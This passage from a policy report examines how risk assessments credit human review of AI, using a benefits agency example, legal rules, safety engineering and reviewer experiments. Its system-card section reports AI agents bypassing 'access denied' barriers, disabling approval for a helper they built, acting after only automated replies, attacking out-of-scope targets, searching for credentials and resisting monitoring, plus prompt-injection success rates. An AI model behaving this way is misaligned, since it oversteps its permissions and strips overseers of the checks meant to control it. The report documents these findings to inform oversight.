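If the agency sends every system with 15 points or more to a review board, the second deduction lets this one bypass the board, even though nobody has added a reviewer, given the officers more time or tested their work. An agency can easily count the officers twice when one team describes the system and another lists its safeguards, because each team counts them only once.

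Human oversight can reasonably count in both the autonomy and safeguard scores, with the first reflecting who makes the decision and the second reflecting how well that person is trained and equipped. This works only if the second deduction is limited to the improvement over an ordinary sign-off, such as the errors that officers catch because the agency gave them the original medical records. The simplest solution is to rate autonomy as if nobody reviewed the output and then count the officer once, as a safeguard. The credit then appears on its own line, where an auditor can ask for evidence.

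Canada's questionnaire also considers the human role in both its risk and mitigation questions. One risk question asks whether the system will only assist a decision-maker. In the mitigation questions on procedural fairness, departments can earn points for letting people override the system's decisions and for logging the overrides. These points affect the result only if they help the department qualify for the deduction. A department can earn points for having an override function even if officers hardly ever use it.

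### Review that a high rating makes compulsory

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a system may make decisions without direct human involvement at impact Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Because the rating determines whether human review is required, this rule makes sense only if the promise of review hasn't already lowered the rating.

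The benefits system could run into this problem. Its raw score of 90 puts it at Level III, where an officer must make the decision, but its 62 mitigation points lower it to Level II, where the directive doesn't require an officer. If the system needed the points for its override function to reach Level II, the ability to overrule it would have removed the requirement that a person make the decision. The agency still couldn't quietly dismiss its officers, because it would have to update the assessment if the system's functions changed.

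*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a similar link between risk and review. A person would monitor a low-risk system and step in when something goes wrong, but would take an active part in the decisions of a medium- or high-risk system. For the most sensitive uses, people would also keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives. This proposal could be circular in the same way as Canada's. If adding a reviewer changed a system's rating from high-risk to low-risk, the framework would call only for monitoring, and removing the reviewer would make the system high-risk again. An assessor can avoid this by basing the form of review on the inherent risk rating and keeping that rating unchanged after review is added.

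The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the problem, because a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk. Systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits are on the Act's list, and having an officer sign the decision does not take them off it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

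- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

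These conditions seem demanding, but they concern what the reviewer is able to do, and an agency could meet all of them with officers who catch 20% of the errors. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the reviewer should be or how to enforce the requirement. She describes companies that dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, then hired some of them back as contractors to supervise it. A benefits agency that cut its experienced officers before looking for reviewers would have the same difficulty.

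When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the AI Act normally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. A rating scheme can legitimately count review twice in this case because there are two reviewers. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, though, the share of false matches that both confirm will probably be higher than 4%.

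### Review that takes a system outside a rule

Some laws apply only when a machine makes the decision, or nearly does. An organisation can avoid them by showing that a person was sufficiently involved, so their scope depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. The main examples are Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software.

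| Rule | When a system falls outside it | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is not based solely on automated processing | Consider all the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision (regulators' guidance) |
| UK Act | A person has meaningful involvement in the decision | No fixed list, but the assessment must consider how far the decision relies on profiling |
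| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system performs a limited task and poses no significant risk | Properly review any result that could change an earlier human assessment, if the system looks for patterns in past decisions |
| California | The technology does not replace or substantially replace human decision-making | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
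| New York City | The software's score neither outweighs every other criterion nor overrules other conclusions | Nothing specific |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires human oversight to be meaningful, so a signature alone does not take a decision outside the article. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found no adequate evidence that their part was much more than symbolic. An agency that relies on its officers' review to keep decisions outside Article 22 should therefore record what they examined.

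In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank using the score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank used the result when it refused one. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, perhaps neither company would have had to answer for the automated part, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

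It's unclear how far this reasoning applies to a recommendation within one agency, but a benefits agency whose officers almost always follow the system should take it seriously. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that review is a formality. Suppose the only errors are the 300 wrongful recommendations to refuse among 10,000 applications. Officers who caught every error would agree with the system 97% of the time, and so would officers who rejected 3% of its recommendations at random. A court or auditor would have to check which recommendations the officers rejected and what they had read.

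The exemption in Article 6(3) of the AI Act gives less credit for human review than it may appear to. It covers four kinds of limited task: narrow procedural work, improving completed human work, finding patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, and preparing for an assessment. Software that sorts applications by benefit type might qualify, but the benefits system recommends the outcome, so it would be hard to argue that it doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, and evaluating someone's health from their medical records to decide on a benefit probably counts as profiling.

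California's test is the clearest about what the reviewer must do. It applies to businesses that make significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and jobs, and those already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rule wouldn't cover a public benefits agency, but one could borrow its three conditions. The second condition requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the output, so an officer who sees only a recommendation and a summary would probably fail it.

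Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law on hiring and promotion software covers them. The law requires an annual bias audit, with published results, for software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city's rules define "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly. The law applies if an employer gives a software score 34% of the weight and two other criteria 33% each, but not if all three have equal weight and the score can't override the others.

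Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used the kind of software the law covers, and others may have concluded that the rule didn't apply to them because their recruiters had enough discretion. But outsiders, including job applicants, can't tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

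An exemption is the largest credit a rating scheme can give for human review, because it removes duties entirely instead of reducing a score. It should require the strongest evidence, but the organisation that benefits is often the first to judge whether it applies. That organisation should at least record why the exemption applies and what its reviewers do, so that a regulator can check.

### How safety engineers limit the credit

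Engineers in hazardous industries have long had to decide how much to rely on a person to prevent an accident. In chemical plants, many use layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event will begin and multiply this by the probability that each protection fails:

accident frequency = starting frequency × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

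Engineers commonly assume a 0.1 probability that an operator's response to an alarm will fail, so counting that response as a layer of protection reduces the estimated accident frequency tenfold. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) suggests this value for initial studies, though a company may claim a larger reduction after a detailed study of the task. Even the ordinary credit requires that the operator have a clear signal, enough time, a documented response and training. The response must also be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the event, so engineers would not normally rely on an operator to correct a mistake that the same operator had just made.

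This method makes double counting obvious. To cut the agency's 300 wrongful refusals a month to 30, a tenfold reduction, officers would have to catch 90% of them. If an assessor entered the same officers as two layers, the calculation would give 3 wrongful refusals a month. Engineers reject such double counting because someone who misses an error in one layer will also miss it in the other.

The benefits officer doesn't clearly qualify even for the single tenfold credit. No alarm sounds when the system misreads a medical record, and the officer has to find the error in a file that may look normal. The officer is more like a worker who checks someone else's routine work. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in a handbook on human reliability for the US nuclear regulator, estimate that such a checker misses an error 10% of the time when using written materials and 20% of the time without them. These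 estimates are for nuclear plants, so the agency can't use them as its own catch rate, but they suggest that a credit larger than tenfold would need unusually good evidence.

Car makers give credit for a driver's ability to avoid harm. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by severity, by how often drivers are exposed to it, and by controllability. The result is a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous safety work, or no special level at all. For the most severe and most frequent hazards, controllability changes the level as follows:

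| Drivers or others who can usually avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|
| Less than 90% | D |
| 90% to 99% | C |
| 99% or more | B |

Under ISO 26262, if fewer than 90% of people can avoid the harm, the rating is not reduced to credit the driver. This threshold is a share of people, so it differs from a catch rate, which is a share of errors. The standard doesn't cap the credit for human control, since a hazard that is controllable in general needs no safety level, but each reduction corresponds to a stated standard of human performance. By contrast, Lehigh University's slider for rating AI lowers the score as soon as someone adds a reviewer, whatever that reviewer achieves.

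Engineers can test that performance. The European car industry's RESPONSE 3 code of practice suggests trials with 20 drivers per scenario. If all 20 succeed, the maker can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would, because if the true share were 85%, all 20 would succeed only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). To show 90% with the same confidence, the maker needs more drivers or other evidence. A benefits agency that gives its officers credit without any trial requires much less proof.

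### The case against the credit, and the case for it

Some financial regulators now doubt that checking individual outputs is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, considered it more important to keep overall accountability. Earlier that year, firms had told the Bank of England that generative AI and agents were straining traditional methods of validation and control as these systems moved into core processes, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

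The benefits agency shows why scale is a problem. If officers spend five minutes on each of 10,000 applications a month, review takes about 833 hours, or roughly six full-time officers working 140 hours each. At 20 minutes per application, the agency needs about 24. An agency that bought the system to save money will be tempted to choose the shorter review, even though officers may need the longer one to read the medical records, and its risk rating may be the same either way.

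Holding a senior manager accountable for the whole process could help, because a manager can change the staffing, the software or the caseload, which an individual officer usually can't. But accountability doesn't catch errors by itself, because a manager who never measures how many wrongful refusals get through is no better informed than an officer who signs without reading.

Ben Green, whose 2022 work Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, objects more generally to relying on reviewers. He argues that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, so these policies legitimise faulty government algorithms without fixing them. He would shift the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. This is a serious objection to giving credit by default, because an agency has less reason to improve a poor system if a reviewer's presence makes it acceptable on paper.

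If rating schemes gave no credit for human review, a system that sends refusals automatically would get the same rating as one whose officers read every file, and an agency could dismiss the officers without affecting its rating. The pressure to cut staff is real in banking, where executives are promoting AI as a way to employ fewer people. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national regulators to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the work AI increasingly handles, including repetitive middle- and back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). Reviewers can also do things the software can't, such as phoning an applicant about a missing letter, and their disagreements with the system can reveal faults that the agency should fix.

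The better argument is for giving human review a small credit that an agency counts once and can increase with evidence. The benefits agency could rate autonomy at 5, as though refusals went out automatically, for a total of 19. It could then deduct one point if officers have the original records, enough time to read them and the authority to disagree. At 18 points the system would still go to the review board, and the agency would have to measure its officers' catch rate before claiming a larger credit.

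## What AI developers test before release, and what a deployer can take from it

Before an agency tests its own officers, it can look at what the model's developer has already tested. Large AI developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that describes the tests and the safeguards. Much of a card is about whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Some cards also cover how well an AI agent avoids harm when it has to ask a person before acting, which is closer to the benefits agency's problem.

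### From a threshold to a release

A developer defines a dangerous capability, tests whether the model has it, adds safeguards if it does, and decides whether they are enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers each step for a model released on 3 September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, and the company rated Astra in three areas:

| Area | Rating |
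|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High |

In biology, a model counts as High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It counts as Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

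OpenAI often tests for these capabilities by comparing the model with human experts. On a test of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, it set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%. It exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, so OpenAI applied that level as a precaution.

One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. In a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra declined to answer many questions and scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals this way is sensible because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses, and someone could later find a way around the refusal. Canada's questionnaire does the opposite and scores an unknown risk as though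 it were low.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity testing, Astra developed a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, with experts supervising but giving it no ideas. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, although Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. OpenAI and Irregular used different targets, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but the rating clearly involved some judgement.

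The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitors that can block or pause its work, and restricted access to its strongest cyber capabilities. An internal advisory group reviewed a confidential report on these safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for release.

Anthropic follows a similar process under its Responsible Scaling Policy. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes misalignment", the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend, with serious consequences. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, also sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

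Developers can also judge a new model by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

Developers can change their thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to a change in version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy. The threshold for new biological and chemical threats used to be whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to cause harm, and is now whether it could replace scarce, world-leading experts. If this reading is right, a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one. An agency that compares cards from different dates should check that the levels are defined the same way.

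### Severe harm on a different scale

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used similar figures to describe catastrophic risks. For Astra, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences.

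The benefits agency could wrongly refuse 300 people a month for years, and the harm would still fall far short of these definitions. The ratings therefore don't show whether a model rated below High is low-risk for deciding benefits, or whether one rated Critical for cybersecurity misreads medical records. The agency needs its own definition of severe harm, based on what happens to an applicant who loses an income.

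Human oversight has no fixed weight in OpenAI's ratings. A model's ability to act without a person's help can raise its level, but adding a supervisor doesn't lower it, because the level describes what the model can do. OpenAI considers supervision afterwards, as one of the safeguards. While developing Astra, for example, it used monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work. Rating the danger first and counting oversight only afterwards avoids the double counting that the draft Singapore guidelines allow. But OpenAI's decision about whether the safeguards are sufficient is still a judgement, and isn't based on a measured rate of how often they catch problems.

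### Results that an agency can use

System cards also report more ordinary failures, and these results are probably more useful to a benefits agency. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. This is a reason to prefer Astra for medical material, but it doesn't show how often the agency's system would make errors, because answering a clinician's question is a different task from reading a patient's file and deciding whether the evidence meets the rules for a benefit.

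OpenAI gives a similar warning about its test of factual errors. It drew the test from conversations in which users had reported mistakes, so the error rates should be much higher than in normal use. The results can help the agency choose between models, but it can't use them as the likelihood scores in its risk assessment.

The agency should also check how well the model resists prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions contained in outside text, such as an applicant's uploaded letter. On one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. In tests by Gray Swan, a security company, attackers who had 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most applicants would never try this, but an agency that accepts documents from the public should plan around the less favourable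 8.5% figure.

These results apply only to the configuration the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Astra's safeguards depend partly on how the customer's software connects to it. One connection method, the Chat Completions API, lacks OpenAI's monitoring for unauthorised actions. With another, some requests can trigger an alert but the monitor can't automatically pause the conversation. A benefits agency that buys its system through a supplier may not know which method the supplier uses, so it should ask.

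Even where the monitoring applies, it runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that the agent can take harmful actions before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also found Astra's behaviour harder to monitor from its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that the developer's monitor will catch what its own officers miss.

Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in September 2026, and one revision corrected the health scores because the company had misconfigured the test. An assessor who relies on a card should record the date of the version used.

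### Agents that ask before they act

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains the clearest early attempt to measure a human check on an agent. Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser for its user, for example to order groceries or send emails. OpenAI classified the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could reverse them. For many consequential actions, such as making a purchase, Operator was supposed to stop and ask the user to confirm.

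OpenAI first tested the agent without these safeguards, on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were potentially severe or at least partly irreversible:

- an email to the wrong person
- two bulk removals of labels from emails
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
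- a wrong item in a food order

With only 100 prompts, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The wrong date for medication was a simple slip in an everyday task, but it could have affected someone's health.

OpenAI then tested whether the agent asked for confirmation when it should. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked 92% of the time on average. OpenAI said that confirmations had reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

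The company also used safeguards other than confirmation. On some websites, such as email services, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. It was also supposed to refuse certain tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and it did so 94% of the time on a test set. A decision about someone's income might therefore have been unsuitable for Operator even with a person ready to confirm it.

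### Asking and noticing

A confirmation prevents an error only if the agent asks and the user then notices that something is wrong:

share of errors stopped = probability that the agent asks × probability that the user notices and stops the error

Both probabilities should be for cases where the agent has made a mistake. OpenAI's 607-task test measured how often the agent asked for confirmation when the type of action required it, but not whether users noticed errors in what they were asked to confirm.

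If the agent asks about 92% of its errors, the result depends heavily on the user:

| User notices | Errors stopped | Errors remaining per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 46% | 54 |
| 20% | 18% | 82 |

On this calculation, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked about to achieve a 90% reduction, which seems very optimistic. The true result could be a little better than the table suggests if the agent asked more often about its worst mistakes. It could also be worse, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may not realise that its next action needs approval.

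Whether the user catches a mistake also depends on what Operator shows them. If it shows a finished email with the wrong address, the user has a fair chance of spotting the error. If it asks whether to delete all the emails it has selected, the user has to check the selection, because the question sounds reasonable whether or not the selection is right. A user who has to approve many actions in a row may also stop paying close attention, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Making the agent ask more often therefore raises the chance that it asks before making a mistake, but may lower the chance that the user notices the mistake.

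### What later tests measured

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's model and repeated the confirmation test (OpenAI, 2025). The new version asked for confirmation more often than the old one, 94% of the time overall and 100% of the time for the financial transactions in the test set. The test did not measure whether the person asked would notice a problem.

The Astra card has a more informative test, because it measures harmful outcomes and not just whether the agent asked. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but always with a safe way to finish the task. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the agent must get the user's approval. The percentages below are the shares of harmful outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases:

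| Model | Without policy | With policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

None of these reductions is close to 90%. The comparison with Operator is rough, because OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, while Operator's error test used everyday ones. But the table is good evidence against assuming that every confirmation step reduces harm equally. The policy more than halved the harmful outcomes for the three older models but made little difference to Astra, which already did better without the policy than the others did with it.

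Confirmation may still be useful despite Astra's small reduction. OpenAI had trained the model to be careful with consequential actions, so the model may already have avoided the mistakes that the policy would otherwise have prevented. The remaining mistakes may be those that the agent doesn't recognise as needing approval.

The effect also varied by type of harm. With the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of sending data where it shouldn't barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%. An agency that handles medical records should care more about the data-sending rate than about the overall average. The test compared agents with different instructions, so it doesn't show how often a tired official would notice a bad request.

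The UK's AI Security Institute found another weak point when it tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%). Confirmation works only if the agent also waits for a real answer and obeys it, so the formula needs a third probability for this. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use.

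Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to attack targets outside the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the institute did not specify whether the agent could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. An agency can apply this with little effort by writing down what its agent may not do, though 2 in 500 is still too many if the action is serious enough.

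### What a release decision tells an agency

A pre-release assessment can change a developer's plans. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it strengthened its safeguards for internal use and paused any work with the model that did not yet meet them.

A newer model can also be safer overall but worse in one respect. OpenAI simulated its employees' past coding work with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged Astra about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehaviour, but more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

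An agency therefore shouldn't assume that an update is at least as safe as the version it tested. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so the agency has time to repeat its own tests.

A developer's decision to release a model is weaker evidence for the agency than a decision to withhold one. If a model can't stay within its authorised scope in the developer's tests, the agency has good reason to keep it away from applicants' files. If a model passes, the agency knows that the developer considers it acceptable for a broad range of customers, most of whom don't decide benefit claims.

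### What the agency must assess for itself

The developer hasn't seen the agency's files. Scanned letters, handwritten notes and local abbreviations could cause mistakes that don't appear in a test of medical knowledge. Before release, the agency should run the system on a sample of past applications for which experienced staff have established the right answer. It should count wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, since a single accuracy figure could hide many wrongful refusals.

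The agency also chooses the system's permissions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that most deployers can't afford to test agents thoroughly. They conclude that people must supervise agents while the agents are working. It seems easier for a benefits agency to start by giving the agent fewer permissions, which leaves fewer possible actions to test.

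The software should enforce those limits rather than rely on the model to follow instructions. In one set of OpenAI tests, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the attempts. Even so, an account that can't open other applicants' files is a much stronger safeguard than a written instruction not to open them.

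The settings for human approval need the same protection. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' work, a user asked Astra to create an automated helper to fix failing software tests. Astra gave the helper more permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. OpenAI's monitor flagged behaviour of this severity or worse in only 34 of 54,218 tasks, but an agency can't rely on a human check that the agent can remove, so only an administrator should be able to change the approval settings.

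No developer knows who the agency's applicants are or how a mistake would harm them. The agency should compare error rates for different illnesses, languages and types of document, because a good average may hide a group for which the system is regularly wrong. It should also check what an applicant can do after a refusal. Someone who can phone an officer and have the decision corrected the same day is harmed much less than someone who must wait months for an appeal.

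The agency also uses its own reviewers. An officer signs every recommendation in the benefits system, so the system already asks for confirmation 100% of the time. A developer's confirmation rate of 92% or 94% therefore gives the agency no information about its officers. Officers catch an error only if they notice it, and OpenAI's confirmation tests did not measure that.

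## What experiments show about reviewers catching AI errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows for certain which of a system's outputs are wrong, so nobody can say what share of the errors a reviewer finds. To measure this, researchers choose cases with known answers, attach an AI output to each, and make some of the outputs wrong on purpose. Often they don't use a working AI system. They write or edit the outputs by hand and tell participants that a system produced them, which lets them control the number and kind of errors.

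### Counting catches and wrong overrides

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's outputs can calculate the catch rate and the wrong override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers replace with wrong answers.

A good experiment also has people judge the same cases without AI. Suppose benefits officers working alone decide 85% of a set of difficult files correctly, but only 60% when the system wrongly recommends refusal. Their catch rate is 60%, but they would have got 15% of the files wrong without the system, so the wrong recommendations account for 25 percentage points of their 40% error rate.

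Researchers can also compare a reviewer's final decision with that reviewer's first decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for examining lumps in the thyroid gland, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often the AI led the clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it helped.

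Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either rate. Take the benefits agency's 10,000 applications a month, and assume that the system's only errors are 300 wrongful recommendations to refuse:

| What the officers do | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 0 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Catch 20%, overturn nothing correct | 60 | 0 | 97.6% |
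| Catch 90%, overturn 2% of the correct ones | 270 | 194 | 97.8% |

An agency could truthfully report 97.6% accuracy while its officers let through 240 of the 300 wrongful refusals. Officers who caught 90% of them would have hardly any better accuracy if they also overturned 2% of the correct recommendations, because there are so many of these that this would add 194 new errors. Some of the new errors would also be wrongful refusals.

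### Why people accept a wrong answer

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, and medical researchers later found it among doctors using software that advises them. A reviewer can follow a wrong output or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In the benefits agency, an officer might accept a wrongful refusal, or never open a specialist's letter that the system left out of its summary. Most experiments plant a visible wrong answer, so they provide less evidence about whether reviewers notice what a system leaves out.

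Limited attention is an influential explanation for why reviewers miss errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They separated complacency, which is relying on the machine, from bias, which is adopting its advice without checking independently, and traced both to how people divide their attention. When a system is usually right and reviewers have more files to get through, checking the original records seems like a poor use of time.

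The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
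|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows each group's catch rate. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a manager who checked only those cases would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced readers. The most experienced group's catch rate was more than double that of the least experienced, but it still missed over half of the errors.

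People also follow wrong suggestions from other people, so some of this effect may have nothing to do with AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by showing teachers a proposed mark and changing only its stated source. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, attributed either to "a colleague" or to an algorithmic grading system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

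The outcome was the average distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which would be 3 points if everyone left the 5 unchanged:

| Proposed mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the difference was 0.30 points after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%. The true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 36%. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

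A harsh mark resembles a wrongful refusal of benefits, so the result is unwelcome for a benefits agency. But the label had a small effect compared with the error that remained under either label. Even with the answer on the screen, teachers removed only about half of the error in harsh marks on average, and they corrected lenient marks even less.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers thinking the AI more competent when it was strict. I'd treat that as a guess, because the teachers answered questions about competence only after giving a mark, and they rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios. The experiment is also limited because each teacher marked a single invented exercise, with no real student affected, and no group marked it without seeing a proposed mark.

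### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

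An officer in the benefits agency faces a similar problem, although reviewing a recommendation is different from searching a picture. Only about one file in 33 contains a wrongful recommendation to refuse, so the officer can get used to agreeing. A more accurate system could make this worse. If an update halved the errors to 150 a month but the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, there would still be 120 wrongful refusals a month.

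Most experiments on AI errors don't reproduce this rarity because doing so would take too many reviews. At an error rate of 3%, a researcher needs about 3,300 reviews to observe 100 errors, compared with 200 at a rate of 50%. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and several other experiments used error rates of 50% or more. These experiments may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch errors from a system that is usually right. They may also understate it, because an officer with a real applicant may try harder than a volunteer with an invented case.

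### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

A system can also start well and then deteriorate, for example after a faulty update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants, 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

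The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell over successive blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before classifying each sound. The other half classified each sound alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second method was meant to make people think before the AI could influence them, and it also measured how well they did without it.

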